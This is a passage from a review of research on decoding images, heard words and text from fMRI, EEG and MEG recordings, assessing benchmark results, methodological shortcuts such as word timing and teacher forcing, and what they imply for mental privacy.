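During training, another network is trained to identify the person from *E<sub>i</sub>*, and the extractor is trained to prevent this. Training also moves *E<sub>i</sub>* closer to the CLIP embedding of the picture and moves the remainder further from it. After training on seven people, *E<sub>i</sub>* should contain information about the picture and little about the person. For the eighth person, ZEBRA uses only *E<sub>i</sub>* and passes the result to an image generator.

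Because of how it works, ZEBRA may discard information about aspects of a picture that a person's brain represents in its own way. A decoder fitted to that person can use this information.

Wang and colleagues compared ZEBRA's drawings with those of decoders fitted to the same people. The scores below come from tests in which a vision model must pick which of two pictures each drawing matches, so chance is 50%. The Inception and CLIP scores mainly reflect what the pictures show, while the AlexNet score reflects visual features such as shapes and textures.

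| Data from the new person | Decoder | CLIP | Inception | AlexNet, fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ZEBRA | 71.5% | 72.2% | 81.2% |
| 1 hour | MindEye2 | 79.2% | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| 1 hour | MindTuner | 83.5% | 84.8% | 93.6% |
| 40 hours | MindEye2 | 93.0% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| 40 hours | MindTuner | 93.8% | 95.6% | 98.8% |

On the CLIP test, ZEBRA's score is halfway between chance and the score MindEye2 gets with 40 hours of data. With one hour, MindEye2 gets about two-thirds of the way from chance to its 40-hour score. If the match scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a two-way score of 71.5% corresponds to picking the right picture out of 200 only about 3.5% of the time.

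The paper describes ZEBRA as comparable to fully fitted decoders on several measures, including SSIM, which compares the structure of two images. ZEBRA scored 0.375, the same as NeuroPictor, a decoder with 40 hours of the person's data, yet NeuroPictor scored 93.3% on the CLIP test. SSIM is a poor guide to whether a drawing shows the right thing. In Zuo and colleagues' EEG experiments, it fell from 0.478 to 0.440 as the CLIP score rose from 64% to 72%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ZEBRA is less accurate about content than decoders with an hour of data, and that it performs worst on rare kinds of object.

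ZEBRA improved with more training participants. For one new person, the CLIP score rose from 63.7% with four participants to 72.3% with seven, and showed no sign of levelling off.

### Is transfer without data still unsolved?

*The Pictorial Cortex*, which describes the problem as "largely unsolved", came out three months after ZEBRA. It presents a decoder, PictorialCortex, that trained on far more people than ZEBRA did. Its first network learned the general structure of brain activity from resting scans of over 40,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health study. The rest of the decoder then trained on data from 209 people in four collections who had looked at pictures or films.

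On the CLIP test, PictorialCortex scored 77.5% and ZEBRA 72.3% for the first participant in the Natural Scenes Dataset, the only person for whom both papers give separate scores. The two sets of test pictures differed slightly. PictorialCortex scored 77.0% for ten people watching films, 68.3% for one person in BOLD5000 and 61.8% for one person in the Natural Object Dataset. The researchers attribute the better result on the Natural Scenes Dataset to its cleaner signal and many repeated showings. The film score may also be inflated, because the test frames came from the same clips as the training frames and may resemble them.

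In these tests, PictorialCortex also had information that would not always be available. It takes the source dataset as an input, and every unseen person came from a dataset that had supplied training participants, so the tests do not show how it would perform on a scanner not used for its training data. The software also standardised the signal over each scanning session, which requires more of the person's recording than the response to a single picture.

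"Largely unsolved" remains a fair description for fMRI. PictorialCortex and ZEBRA can recover some information about what an unseen person is looking at, but the images they produce are often wrong. Training on more volunteers may not be enough to fix this. PictorialCortex improved most when the training group grew from 10 to 25 people, and its gains were small by the time the group reached 209. ZEBRA improved steeply from four to seven people, but that is the part of the range where gains come most easily.

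### EEG decoders and unlabelled recordings

Three EEG papers from 2026 report tests on the THINGS-EEG2 dataset. The decoder trains on nine people and must identify which of 200 pictures the tenth person saw. Each picture shows a different kind of object, none of which appeared in training. Chance is 0.5% for the first guess and 2.5% for the top five.

*What Does the Brain See?* (Yadav, Lotey and colleagues, 2026) reports an EEG decoder that ranked the right answer first 15.3% of the time for a new person and in the top five 45.4% of the time. The same design trained on a person's own recordings was right 54.8% of the time. When trained on three of a person's recording sessions and tested on the fourth, it was right 40.8% of the time. That decoder had less training data, but electrode contact and the person's state also change between sessions. An old EEG recording of someone is therefore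 useful for decoding them later, though less useful than a fresh one.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPSC*, reached 23.7% accuracy for the first guess and 49.2% for the top five. They call their method zero-shot, but it uses a batch of unlabelled recordings from the new person. The software estimates embeddings from those recordings, measures their average and spread, then adjusts the embeddings to be more like those of the training pictures. For one participant, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 19.5% after a simple shift and rescaling, and to 24.0% with the full method. Earlier decoders that Lu and colleagues list scored between 6.2% and 16.4%.

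They also used an image generator to recreate the pictures people saw, and the results scored 71% on the two-way CLIP test, averaged over all ten people. The generator was not the main obstacle, since it scored over 99% when given each picture's true embedding instead of an estimate from EEG.

Zuo and colleagues obtained the best result without any calibration. They expanded the training data for two existing EEG decoders by adding averages of several people's responses to the same picture. The decoders were then right 28.2% and 36.6% of the time. Averaging reduces what is peculiar to each person's response and leaves more of what the responses have in common.

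The same idea underlies their calibration method, CHORUS. Suppose that person *p*'s response to picture *i*, once converted into an embedding, is

*h<sub>p,i</sub>* = *v<sub>i</sub>* + *δ<sub>i</sub>* + *e<sub>p,i</sub>*,

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the picture's own embedding, *δ<sub>i</sub>* is a deviation from it that everyone shares, and *e<sub>p,i</sub>* is an independent personal deviation with average squared size *η*². The expected squared distance from a new person's response is then:

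- *η*² + ‖*δ<sub>i</sub>*‖² to the picture's embedding
- 2*η*² to one other person's response
- *η*² + *η*²/*S* to the average response of *S* other people

A group average is thus a better guide to a new person than any single volunteer, and can be better than the picture itself. With nine people in the average, its distance from the new person is already close to its minimum, which would help explain the diminishing returns from extra volunteers. However, the model leaves out correlations between people, and Zuo and colleagues use it only to predict which reference should be closest.

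CHORUS predicts the group's average response to each of the 200 candidate pictures. It then shifts the new person's unlabelled responses towards these predictions, tentatively matches each response to a picture, and rotates all the responses together to improve the fit. It repeats the matching and rotating until the pairs stop changing, then does the same with the pictures' own embeddings.

| Data from the new person | Source | Right first guess out of 200 |
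|---|---|---|
| None | Yadav and colleagues | 15.3% |
| None | Zuo and colleagues | 28.2% or 36.6% |
| Unlabelled batch | Lu and colleagues | 23.7% |
| Unlabelled batch and the 200 candidate pictures | Zuo and colleagues | 78.4% or 73.4% |
| 10 labelled examples | Zuo and colleagues | 41.6% or 41.3% |
| 200 labelled examples | Zuo and colleagues | 60.4% or 57.4% |
| The person's own training recordings | Yadav and colleagues | 54.8% |

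Where the table gives two scores, they are for the two decoders that Zuo and colleagues used, in the same order throughout.

Zuo and colleagues calibrated CHORUS on a person's responses to 100 pictures, froze it and tested it on the same person's responses to 100 others. It picked the right picture out of the second hundred 75% of the time, compared with 50% without calibration. It had therefore learned something about how that person's responses differ from other people's that carried over to new pictures. Calibrating on about 75 pictures gave nearly the full benefit, but calibrating on only two made the decoder worse than no calibration.

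Whoever holds a person's recordings can fit a decoder to that person without labels if they know roughly what the person was shown. For privacy, this matters more than the 78% score. The approach also worked with fMRI. With 1,000 candidates, it raised the accuracy of MindEye2 versions already fitted on one session per person from 66% to 85%. Individual results ranged from 69% to almost 100%.

### From the test set to ordinary life

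The EEG scores depend on averaging across 80 showings of each test picture. With four showings per picture, CHORUS's accuracy with an unlabelled batch fell from 78% to 24% for one decoder and from 73% to 15% for the other. ZEBRA's scores also come from averaging across three showings.

Averaging responses requires knowing which ones belong to the same picture. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that even their simulation of decoding as data arrive relies on a known presentation schedule. The "unlabelled" data therefore still record when a picture was repeated, though not what the picture was. In daily life, a person rarely sees exactly the same view twice, and an eavesdropper would not have the schedule.

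A short candidate list also makes identification easier. When Zuo and colleagues added 800 distractors, making 1,000 candidates, accuracy with an unlabelled batch fell to about one in three, which is still over 300 times chance. Wrong guesses can also reveal the kind of picture a person is seeing. Across four EEG decoders, between 29% and 40% of CHORUS's wrong first choices belonged to the same broad category as the true picture, compared with 14% by chance. Someone who wants to know only whether a person is looking at an animal or a vehicle needs less accuracy than these tests require.

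Cheaper equipment lowers the scores further. Zuo and colleagues tested one of the two decoders on recordings of 20 people made with a consumer-grade 32-electrode system. It scored 10.5% without calibration and 20.2% with an unlabelled batch, again out of 200 pictures. They had trained it on other people's recordings from the same equipment.

Accuracy also varies widely around the average. In the main EEG test, CHORUS's accuracy ranged from 63% for one person to 90% for another. For years, research groups have developed their methods using data from the same ten people. Each test leaves one of them out of training, but researchers tend to keep and publish the designs that happen to suit this group, so results on newly recorded people would be stronger evidence.

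All of these scores come from people who cooperated in the experiment. None of these papers reports a test in which participants looked away, closed their eyes or deliberately ignored the pictures. Closing the eyes would almost certainly prevent decoding, because these decoders rely on the brain's response to a visible picture. For the same reason, the results provide little evidence about decoding imagined pictures.

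Thinking about something else while looking at a picture might protect a person less than it did against the Texas language decoder. That decoder followed whatever the listener attended to, whereas a picture activates the visual cortex whenever the person's eyes are open, even if they are thinking about something else. *The Pictorial Cortex* lists changes in attention among the reasons why the same picture evokes different responses on different occasions, so distraction would probably make decoding harder. It is unknown how much harder, and averaging over repeated showings would reduce the effect of occasional lapses. An operator could use a camera to spot closed eyes and discard those recordings, but distraction would be harder to detect.

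## Recognising heard words from MEG

Image decoders can beat chance on people who have given no calibration data, but it is less clear whether decoders that recognise heard words can. In September 2026, two Oxford researchers showed that a leading method for decoding words from MEG scored almost the same when they replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals. This undermines many earlier scores, including some that seemed to show how little data a decoder needs from a new person.

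### LibriBrain100 and the 2026 PNPL competition

Much of this research uses one public collection of MEG recordings. *LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 100 hours of recordings from 33 healthy volunteers who listened to speech. About 80 hours come from a single person, who heard all the Sherlock Holmes books, sets of sentences chosen to cover the sounds of English, and 30 podcast stories. The other 32 each heard two Sherlock Holmes chapters, which took about 40 minutes.

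The lab that made the recordings, the Parker Jones Neural Processing Lab (PNPL) at Oxford, ran an open competition from July to October 2026. Entrants' software had to recognise which of 50 words a person was hearing. One track used the person with 80 hours of recordings. The other used the 32 people with little data, plus eight people outside the public collection for whom entrants got no training data. The organisers released test recordings of these eight people without the word labels, so a decoder could still adapt to their brain activity.

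Mantegna and colleagues published reference scores for entrants to beat. For the person with 80 hours, they used a decoder that Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues introduced in 2025. For the 32 others, their best score came from MEG-XL, a model that first learns the general structure of MEG signals from about 300 hours of unlabelled recordings of 800 people. They fine-tuned it on about ten minutes of labelled data from each of the 32.

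| People tested | Decoder | Right first guess | Right word in top ten | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, about 80 hours | d'Ascoli | 25.6% | 73.2% | 0.220 |
| 32 people, little data each | MEG-XL | 6.2% | 43.0% | 0.014 |
| 32 people, little data each | d'Ascoli | 5.1% | 33.1% | 0.009 |
| Chance level | | 2.0% | 20.0% | 0 |

None of these scores covers the eight people with no training data. The organisers planned to announce the winners on 1 December 2026, but the ranking is based on accuracy across everyone in the track. A winning total would therefore not show how well a decoder did on those eight unless the organisers also reported the scores for them separately.

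### Accuracy and bits per word

Top-10 accuracy makes the person with 80 hours of data and the 32 others look closer than they are. The organisers also estimated how much information each decoded word carries, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their measure multiplies two quantities:

bits per word = *C* × *I*

*C* is the share of everyday English that the 50 words account for, and *I* is how much the decoder's output reveals about which of them the person heard.

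A simple case shows why the gap is so much wider in bits. Suppose that the 50 words are equally likely, that the decoder's first guess is right with probability *p*, and that its wrong guesses fall evenly on the other 49 words. Then

*I* = log₂ 50 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ ((1 − *p*)/49)

The formula gives zero bits when *p* is 2%, the chance level. It gives 0.04 bits when *p* is 6.2% and about 15 times as much, 0.65 bits, when *p* is 25.6%. The published figures, 0.014 and 0.220, differ by a factor of about 16. They are roughly a third of the formula's values, which would make sense if the 50 words made up about a third of everyday English.

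A decoder would need about 70 words at 0.014 bits per word, or four or five words at 0.220 bits per word, to gain as much information as one yes-or-no answer provides.

A decoder can score higher on one list of words than on another while revealing less about what someone hears. The organisers also tested the d'Ascoli decoder on 50 words from a 2021 study of a paralysed person with a brain implant. The right word was among the decoder's top ten guesses 83.6% of the time, but each word carried only 0.157 bits, because those words make up less of everyday English.

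### A shortcut through word timing

The d'Ascoli decoder cuts a three-second window from the MEG recording at the start of each word. A neural network then predicts all the words in a sentence together from their windows. In the original study, this improved accuracy by 50% on average compared with decoding each word separately. A plausible explanation is that the network used the context of the sentence to interpret the brain activity.

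Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, found that the improvement probably came from somewhere else. Most words last much less than three seconds, so the windows overlap. If the next word starts *d* samples later, the same stretch of recording appears in both windows, shifted by *d*:

*x<sub>i</sub>*[*n* + *d*] = *x*<sub>*i*+1</sub>[*n*]

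Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the window for word *i* and *n* counts samples from the start of a window. Finding *d* only requires sliding one window along the other until the shared part matches:

*d* = argmin<sub>*ℓ*</sub> Σ<sub>*n*</sub> (*x<sub>i</sub>*[*n* + *ℓ*] − *x*<sub>*i*+1</sub>[*n*])²

The interval between the starts of two consecutive words correlates strongly (0.90) with the duration of the first word. Duration narrows down which word was heard, since "the" is usually much shorter than "because". A network can therefore learn to use these intervals to predict words without learning anything about the brain.

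To test whether it did, Jayalath and Parker Jones generated random, smoothly varying signals unrelated to the speech. They cut windows from these signals at the real word starts and trained the same decoder on them. They also trained a network only on the intervals between words. All the tests used the person with 80 hours of data and the 50 most frequent words.

| Input | Right first guess |
|---|---|
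| Real MEG, words decoded together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signals with the same overlaps | 22.0% |
| Intervals between words only | 22.9% |
| Real MEG, each word decoded separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signals without overlaps | 5.8% |
| Chance level | 2.0% |

The 5.8% is above chance even though these signals contained neither brain activity nor word lengths. The network may have learned which words tend to appear at which position in a sentence.

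Two decoders can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so equal scores do not prove that the original decoder ignored brain activity. However, other evidence suggests that it relied heavily on timing. It was much more accurate on words whose duration varied little between occurrences. When a word was unusually long or short, it tended to predict words that typically have that duration.

The original study's results fit this explanation. In two of its nine datasets, people read words that all stayed on the screen for the same length of time, so timing carried no information about the words. Those were the only two datasets in which decoding words together did not help.

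Jayalath and Parker Jones also built sentences from separate recordings of each word, so that no windows overlapped. The original decoder was far less accurate on these sentences. Retraining it on such sentences recovered some of the loss, but the decoder still did no better than decoding each word separately. The sentences also lacked any brain activity that normally carries over from one word to the next, so the test does not rule out that context could help in another design.

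### Which scores are in doubt

The finding most directly affects the competition's 73.2% reference score, because both came from the same decoder and person. The word list and test recordings were different, so nobody can say exactly how much of the score depends on timing. But the decoder's first guess was right 25.6% of the time in the competition's test, not much better than the 22.0% achieved with artificial signals in the later test. Much of the 0.220 bits per word may therefore be information about word lengths.

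MEG-XL has the same weakness. It processes up to 50 consecutive, overlapping windows together, according to Yang and Duan's *Technical Report on RUNE* (2026). Jayalath and Parker Jones did not run their artificial-signal test on MEG-XL, so it is unclear how much of its 43.0% comes from timing. Its first guess was right only 6.2% of the time, far less often than timing alone allows, so it had clearly not learned to use word lengths as well as it could have, perhaps because it had too few labelled words.

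Yang and Duan also found two faults in the released MEG-XL code that had lowered its scores. In their tests on the person with 80 hours of data, correcting the faults raised top-10 accuracy from 53.0% to 60.2%. Their own system, RUNE, reached 64.1%, compared with 47.2% for the published version of MEG-XL. They acknowledge that overlapping windows reveal timing in RUNE too, and that RUNE needs separate tests on unseen people. They chose the final version of RUNE from 20 candidates by comparing scores on the test data, which tends to inflate the result. The faulty code could have lowered the published MEG-XL scores while timing information raised them.

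The doubtful results that matter most for privacy concern how well MEG-XL transfers to new people. When Mantegna and colleagues added the 80 hours from one person to the training data, accuracy on the 32 others rose by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy was also about the same for people with roughly ten minutes of training data as for those with 40. The researchers concluded that most of the accuracy came from transfer between people. If so, withholding data would offer little protection, because a decoder could get most of its accuracy from someone else's 80 hours.

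But word lengths also transfer between people, since "the" is short whoever hears it. Jayalath and Parker Jones trained decoders on the person with 80 hours of data and tested them on the 32 others. The decoder trained on artificial signals was about as accurate as the one trained on real MEG. The same narrator read nearly all the Sherlock Holmes books, which probably made word lengths even more predictable. The 15-point improvement may therefore come partly or mainly from learning how long each word usually lasts. The comparison between ten and 40 minutes has another weakness, because it used different groups of people instead of giving the same people less data.

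The same problem applies to the eight people with no training data. A competition entry that processes overlapping windows together could score well above 20% on them without using their brain activity. Anyone interpreting such a score should first check how the same software scores on artificial signals with the same timing.

Timing would be of little use for decoding private thoughts, because researchers get each word's start time from the audio, and anyone with the audio already knows the words. It could also make a test of resistance misleading. If a listener silently told a different story, the windows would still overlap in the same way, and a decoder that relies on timing might score nearly as well as before. An investigator could then wrongly conclude that the listener had failed to hide what they were hearing.

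### Brain2Qwerty and typed sentences

Brain2Qwerty, a decoder of typed sentences, also uses overlapping windows, but timing does not explain its results. When Jayalath and Parker Jones trained it on artificial signals, it identified 6.8% of characters, compared with 34.9% using real MEG and 3.45% by chance. These figures weight every character equally, however often it occurs.

*Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the volunteers typed memorised sentences. *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Frontier, 2026) reports that there were 35 volunteers and that the decoder got an average of 29% of characters wrong with MEG and 65% with EEG. With MEG, individual error rates ranged from 18% to 47%. A successor, Brain2Qwerty v2, appeared in August 2026 and does not need windows aligned to each keystroke.

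Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* presents Brain2Qwerty as a path to communication without surgery, though the organisers of the PNPL competition see no clear way for patients who cannot move their fingers to use this kind of decoder. Brain2Qwerty matters less for mental privacy than its accuracy suggests, because a person can decline to type, and someone who types in front of an investigator reveals the text anyway.

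### Decoding each word separately

Jayalath and Parker Jones removed the timing shortcut by decoding each word's window separately. Their system, SimpleB2T, uses a network about a tenth the size of the d'Ascoli decoder. It turns each window into an embedding and compares this with the embeddings of 92 possible words. Two further steps use repeated recordings and ordinary English.

If the person has heard the same word *k* times, SimpleB2T averages the embeddings from the *k* recordings:

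*m* = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *z<sub>j</sub>*

Each *z<sub>j</sub>* has length 1, so *m* is longer when the embeddings point in similar directions. SimpleB2T gives more weight to the brain data when they agree. It then looks for the sentence *y*, made up of words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, with the highest total score:

*S*(*y*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *A<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>*) + λ log P(*y*)

*A<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>*) measures how well the brain data at position *i* match the proposed word. P(*y*) is the probability a language model assigns to the sentence, and λ sets the weight given to that probability. The Texas fMRI decoder also combines brain activity with a language model, but the choice of words here is much narrower.

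The researchers tested SimpleB2T on 100 short sentences that a hospital patient might use, such as requests for water or help.

| Information used | Recordings per word | Word error rate | Sentences entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 0 | 73.8% | 2.0% |
| Brain data and language model | 1 | 65.6% | 6.4% |
| Brain data only | 5 | 74.3% | Not given |
| Brain data and language model | 5 | 36.6% | 26.0% |

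*Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best word error rate in earlier work on decoding sentences from noninvasive recordings of this kind was 88%. SimpleB2T's result looks far better, but its sentences came from a small and predictable set. Without any brain data, the language model had an error rate of 73.8%, and adding one recording of each word lowered this by only about eight percentage points.

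With five recordings per word, the brain data contributed much more. Replacing the brain data with noise raised the error rate from 36.6% to 97.1%, and assigning real brain data to the wrong words raised it to 88.3%, so the language model could not have produced the 36.6% result by itself. In the same test, where timing could no longer help, the older decoder had an error rate of 79.4% with five recordings per word and the same language model, which was worse than the language model alone.

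SimpleB2T's results depend on several conditions that would rarely hold for an unwilling person:

- **Data from the person.** The network trained on about 66 hours of labelled recordings from the person it was tested on. Jayalath and Parker Jones did not report how it did on anyone else.
- **A short word list.** Every word in the test was one of 92 that the decoder could choose from.
- **Known timing.** The software had the start of every word and the number of words in each sentence.
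- **A known subject.** The researchers told the language model that a patient was making a short request to hospital staff. With a generic prompt, the error rate was 55.2% instead of 36.6%.

The person also never heard the test sentences whole, because the researchers assembled them from MEG recordings of individual words in audiobooks, podcasts and other speech. This prevented overlap between windows, but the test therefore does not show how well SimpleB2T would decode a real request.

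As with repeated pictures, averaging the recordings requires knowing which ones belong together, and an eavesdropper would have no transcript to show this. The 65.6% from single recordings is therefore closer to what an eavesdropper could expect if the other conditions hold.

Other work on MEG speech decoding also relies heavily on repetition. Özdogan and colleagues trained decoders to tell apart 39 speech sounds, using recordings of the same person who later provided the 80 hours. Their best method was right 24% of the time when it combined ten recordings of the same sound, and 64% when it combined 100. A patient who wants to communicate can repeat a word as often as necessary, which someone who does not want to be decoded has no reason to do.

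Some of these conditions may become easier to meet. In PNPL's 2025 competition, the winning software scored 95.6% at detecting whether the same person was hearing speech, on a measure that accounts for both misses and false alarms. Jayalath and Parker Jones suggest that a communication device could use speech detection to find each word, especially if users attempted one word at a time. Finding the boundaries between words in continuous speech is harder, and they did not test it.

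### Matching speech to unseen listeners

The clearest evidence that a speech decoder can work on people who have given it no data comes from the simpler task of matching brain activity to the audio a person is hearing. In *Cross-Subject Generalization in Decoding Perceived Speech from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a decoder could do this with three seconds of brain activity. They used one MEG dataset and two EEG datasets, with 47 people in total. For each person, they trained the decoder on everyone else in the same dataset and tested it on speech that was also new to it.

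Like the image decoders, the decoder compares embeddings. It uses a speech model called wav2vec to embed the candidate audio clips. It also uses the sensors' positions to convert the signals to a common set of 270 channels, which makes recordings more comparable between people.

The decoder's accuracy was significantly above chance for 21 of the 47 people without training on any of their own data. The table also gives the average accuracy after the researchers fine-tuned the decoder on each person's labelled recordings.

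| Recordings | Unseen people above chance | Candidate clips | Top-10 accuracy after fine-tuning | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, English stories | 1 of 3 | 1,024 | 61.3% | 1.0% |
| EEG, Chinese story | 12 of 25 | 128 | 43.0% | 7.8% |
| EEG, English story | 8 of 19 | 128 | 39.9% | 7.8% |

Word timing is unlikely to explain these results. Zhang and colleagues cut the recordings every 1.5 seconds, regardless of where words began, and the decoder processed each clip separately, so it could not infer word lengths from the spacing of the clips.

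Luck is also an unlikely explanation. If the significance threshold was the usual 5%, about two or three of the 47 people would pass by chance, far fewer than the 21 who did. However, a score can be significantly above chance and still be too low to be useful. The 61.3%, 43.0% and 39.9% figures all required labelled data from the person, so they are not evidence of what the decoder can do without it.

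The results also don't show that the other 26 people are protected. A weak effect can be hard to detect in a short test, and the English EEG dataset had about an hour of recordings per person, of which the researchers kept only a fifth for testing. The decoder might also have worked on more people if it had trained on a larger group. In the MEG dataset, it had only two other people to learn from each time, so the result of one in three is very weak evidence of how common successful transfer would be.

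Other people's recordings helped much more when the decoder also had data from the person being decoded. With only that person's data, the same design reached 25.7% on the MEG dataset, 27.7% on the Chinese EEG dataset and 18.1% on the English one. Training first on other people raised these to the scores in the table. In the fMRI experiments of Jalouzot and colleagues, pooling several people's recordings did not help overall. The difference could come from the recording method, the task or the way the decoders combined people's data. But the MEG and EEG results show that recording other people can make someone easier to decode if that person has already given labelled data.

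If the clips being compared include what a person heard, matching might help identify which of several broadcasts they were listening to, but it would not reveal what they thought about it. The decoder can also match a clip by the sound of the speech without recovering its meaning.

Distraction might therefore work less well than it did against the Texas fMRI decoder, which relied on brain activity related to meaning. Someone who hears speech while thinking about something else may still process its sound, and closing their eyes would not stop them from hearing it. Zhang and colleagues did not report asking any listeners to ignore the speech, so their study does not show how much protection distraction would give.

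## Text and speech from EEG, including consumer headsets

EEG is cheap and portable, so it is the recording method most likely to reach people outside a laboratory, in headsets and headphones for gaming, meditation and office work. But the signal is weak. Altaheri, Karray and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* that only about 5% of the original brain activity reaches the electrodes on the scalp.

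Since 2022, several research groups have reported turning EEG into whole sentences, but much of their apparent success came from how they tested the software.

### Supplying the correct words during the test

Most of these systems use ZuCo, a public collection of EEG recordings from 30 people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. The software converts the EEG for each word into numbers and passes them to a language model, which writes the sentence one word at a time. To speed up learning, developers often train the model with teacher forcing, which means giving it the correct earlier words at every step, even if it guessed them wrongly.

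Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, pointed out that developers had also used teacher forcing during testing. Let *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on be the correct words and *ŷ*₁, *ŷ*₂ and so on the software's guesses. A decoder working on a real person has to choose each word from its own earlier guesses:

*ŷ<sub>t</sub>* = argmax<sub>*w*</sub> P(*w* | *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, EEG)

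In the tests, it chose each word from the correct ones:

*ŷ<sub>t</sub>* = argmax<sub>*w*</sub> P(*w* | *y*₁, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, EEG)

An invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose that someone reads "She was born in Lisbon and moved to the United States", and that the software ignores the EEG completely. It might guess as follows:

| Correct words supplied | Guess | True next word |
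|---|---|---|
| None | He | She |
| She | was | was |
| She was | born | born |
| She was born | in | in |
| … born in | London | Lisbon |
| … in Lisbon | and | and |
| … Lisbon and | grew | moved |
| … and moved | to | to |
| … moved to | London | the |
| … to the | United | United |
| … the United | States | States |

Seven of the eleven guesses are right, so the software would score 64% on BLEU-1, which is roughly the share of its words that also appear in the true text. Yet it got the person, the birthplace and the main event wrong, and it got "United States" right only because the test had just supplied "moved to the". If it had to continue from its own guesses, it might write fluent English that contains no information from the reader's brain, such as "He was born in London and grew up in a small house by the river".

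To find out whether real systems worked like this, Jo and colleagues trained and tested a leading one on EEG and on random numbers, then repeated the experiment with two other language models. The table gives BLEU-1 scores for one set of ZuCo recordings.

| Language model | Correct words supplied? | EEG | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Yes | 39.3% | 39.7% |
| BART | No | 13.7% | 14.2% |
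| Pegasus | Yes | 38.2% | 39.2% |
| Pegasus | No | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| T5 | Yes | 43.5% | 43.6% |
| T5 | No | 16.6% | 15.5% |

Supplying the models with the correct words at least roughly tripled their scores, while the EEG added almost nothing. When T5 had to rely on its own guesses, it scored about one percentage point higher on EEG, but this gap halved on a second set of recordings. Without the correct words, the BART system produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" for a lukewarm film review.

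The Llama decoder that Suvakovic and colleagues built from fMRI failed in the same way. Neither result rules out that a better decoder could find language in the recordings.

### A decoder that does respond to EEG

*Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder called SEMKEY that works without being given the correct words. It first uses the EEG to estimate a sentence's topic, emotional tone, length and predictability. A language model then writes a sentence to fit these estimates, using the EEG again for each word.

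SEMKEY was tested on ZuCo sentences left out of its training data. Its output was closer in meaning to the true sentence than to any of 23 others in 16.2% of cases, compared with 4.2% by chance. When the input was noise instead of EEG, the score fell to chance and the output became strings of repeated letters.

SEMKEY therefore uses the recordings, but it recovers little of the text. Its output contained only 2.7% of the nouns, verbs and other content words in the true sentences. When someone read about the British writer Aldous Huxley, it produced a biographical sentence about "Nicola Carvinsky", an American politician, actress, producer and writer. The type of sentence and one occupation were correct, but the name, dates and nationality were wrong.

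Some of the 16.2% may come from such broad categories. SEMKEY chose between only two topics, factual text and film reviews, and was right 83.5% of the time. If the topics were equally common, picking a random sentence on the chosen topic would score about 7% (0.835/12). Estimates of tone and length could raise that score further.

SEMKEY also received a label for the dataset, which could reveal the topic because the second part of ZuCo contains only Wikipedia sentences. The noise test does not rule this out, because gibberish would match no sentence regardless of what the label contributed. SEMKEY was also given a label for each reader, and all 30 readers had supplied training data, so the result is not evidence that it would work on someone whose data it was not trained on.

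### Silent recall and silent reading

In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (July 2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested EEG decoders under conditions closer to real use. They argued that earlier datasets had neglected how much one person's EEG changes over time, as electrodes shift and attention drifts. Their benchmark dataset, COFETT, contains recordings of the same person recalling the same sentence on many occasions.

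The researchers gave seven volunteers five days of meditation training, tested their attention and kept the two who did best, a man of 26 and a woman of 25. Over eight days, each completed about 8,500 trials while wearing a cap with 128 electrodes. In each trial, they read a short everyday sentence in Chinese word by word, then silently recalled it the same way. Each sentence appeared four times during the first four days, and a smaller set of 252 sentences appeared 16 times each during the last four.

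The decoders used only the EEG from the recall phase, and the researchers trained a separate one for each participant. They also made the task easier by having each decoder predict the sentence's embedding instead of its text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true embeddings. Eight decoders scored between 0.09 and 0.17 on EEG, and between 0.01 and 0.07 on noise.

This is evidence that EEG carries a little information about a silently recalled sentence. A correlation of 0.17 means the prediction accounts for about 3% of the variation in the embedding. When the best decoder generated text, it scored 16.2% on BLEU-1 with EEG and 16.0% with noise, and its word error rate was about 110% with either.

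The decoders were also tested on sentences they had been trained on, an advantage that would be rare outside an experiment. In a further analysis, the researchers trained the best decoder on earlier repetitions of each sentence and tested it on the last two. Adding different sentences to the training data brought no further improvement, so the decoder was at least partly recognising sentences from its training data.

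The benchmark offers little encouragement for decoding across people. The researchers compared pairs of recordings directly, using a measure on which a higher percentage means greater similarity:

| Recordings compared | Same sentence | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, close in time | 21.7% | 21.5% |
| Same person, different days | 18.3% | 17.7% |
| Different people | 14.3% | 14.8% |

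The recordings varied far more with the day and the person than with the sentence. When the two people recalled the same sentence, their recordings were no more similar on this measure than when they recalled different ones, although a second measure showed a slight resemblance. A trained decoder can find patterns that a direct comparison misses, but it would have very little sentence-related signal to use.

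The researchers estimated that EEG decoders would need about 700 repetitions of each sentence, or some 40 times more data, to match meanings as well as software matches translations between languages. Recording that many repetitions of 252 sentences would take about 175 days at the experiment's pace. The estimate assumes that accuracy keeps rising linearly, so the decoders could need even more data.

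Reading is a quicker way to collect data than recall. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) recorded one person for 49 hours with 19 dry electrodes. The participant read about 240,000 words of fiction, one word at a time. The fonts, sizes and colours varied so that the decoder could not rely as much on a word's appearance.

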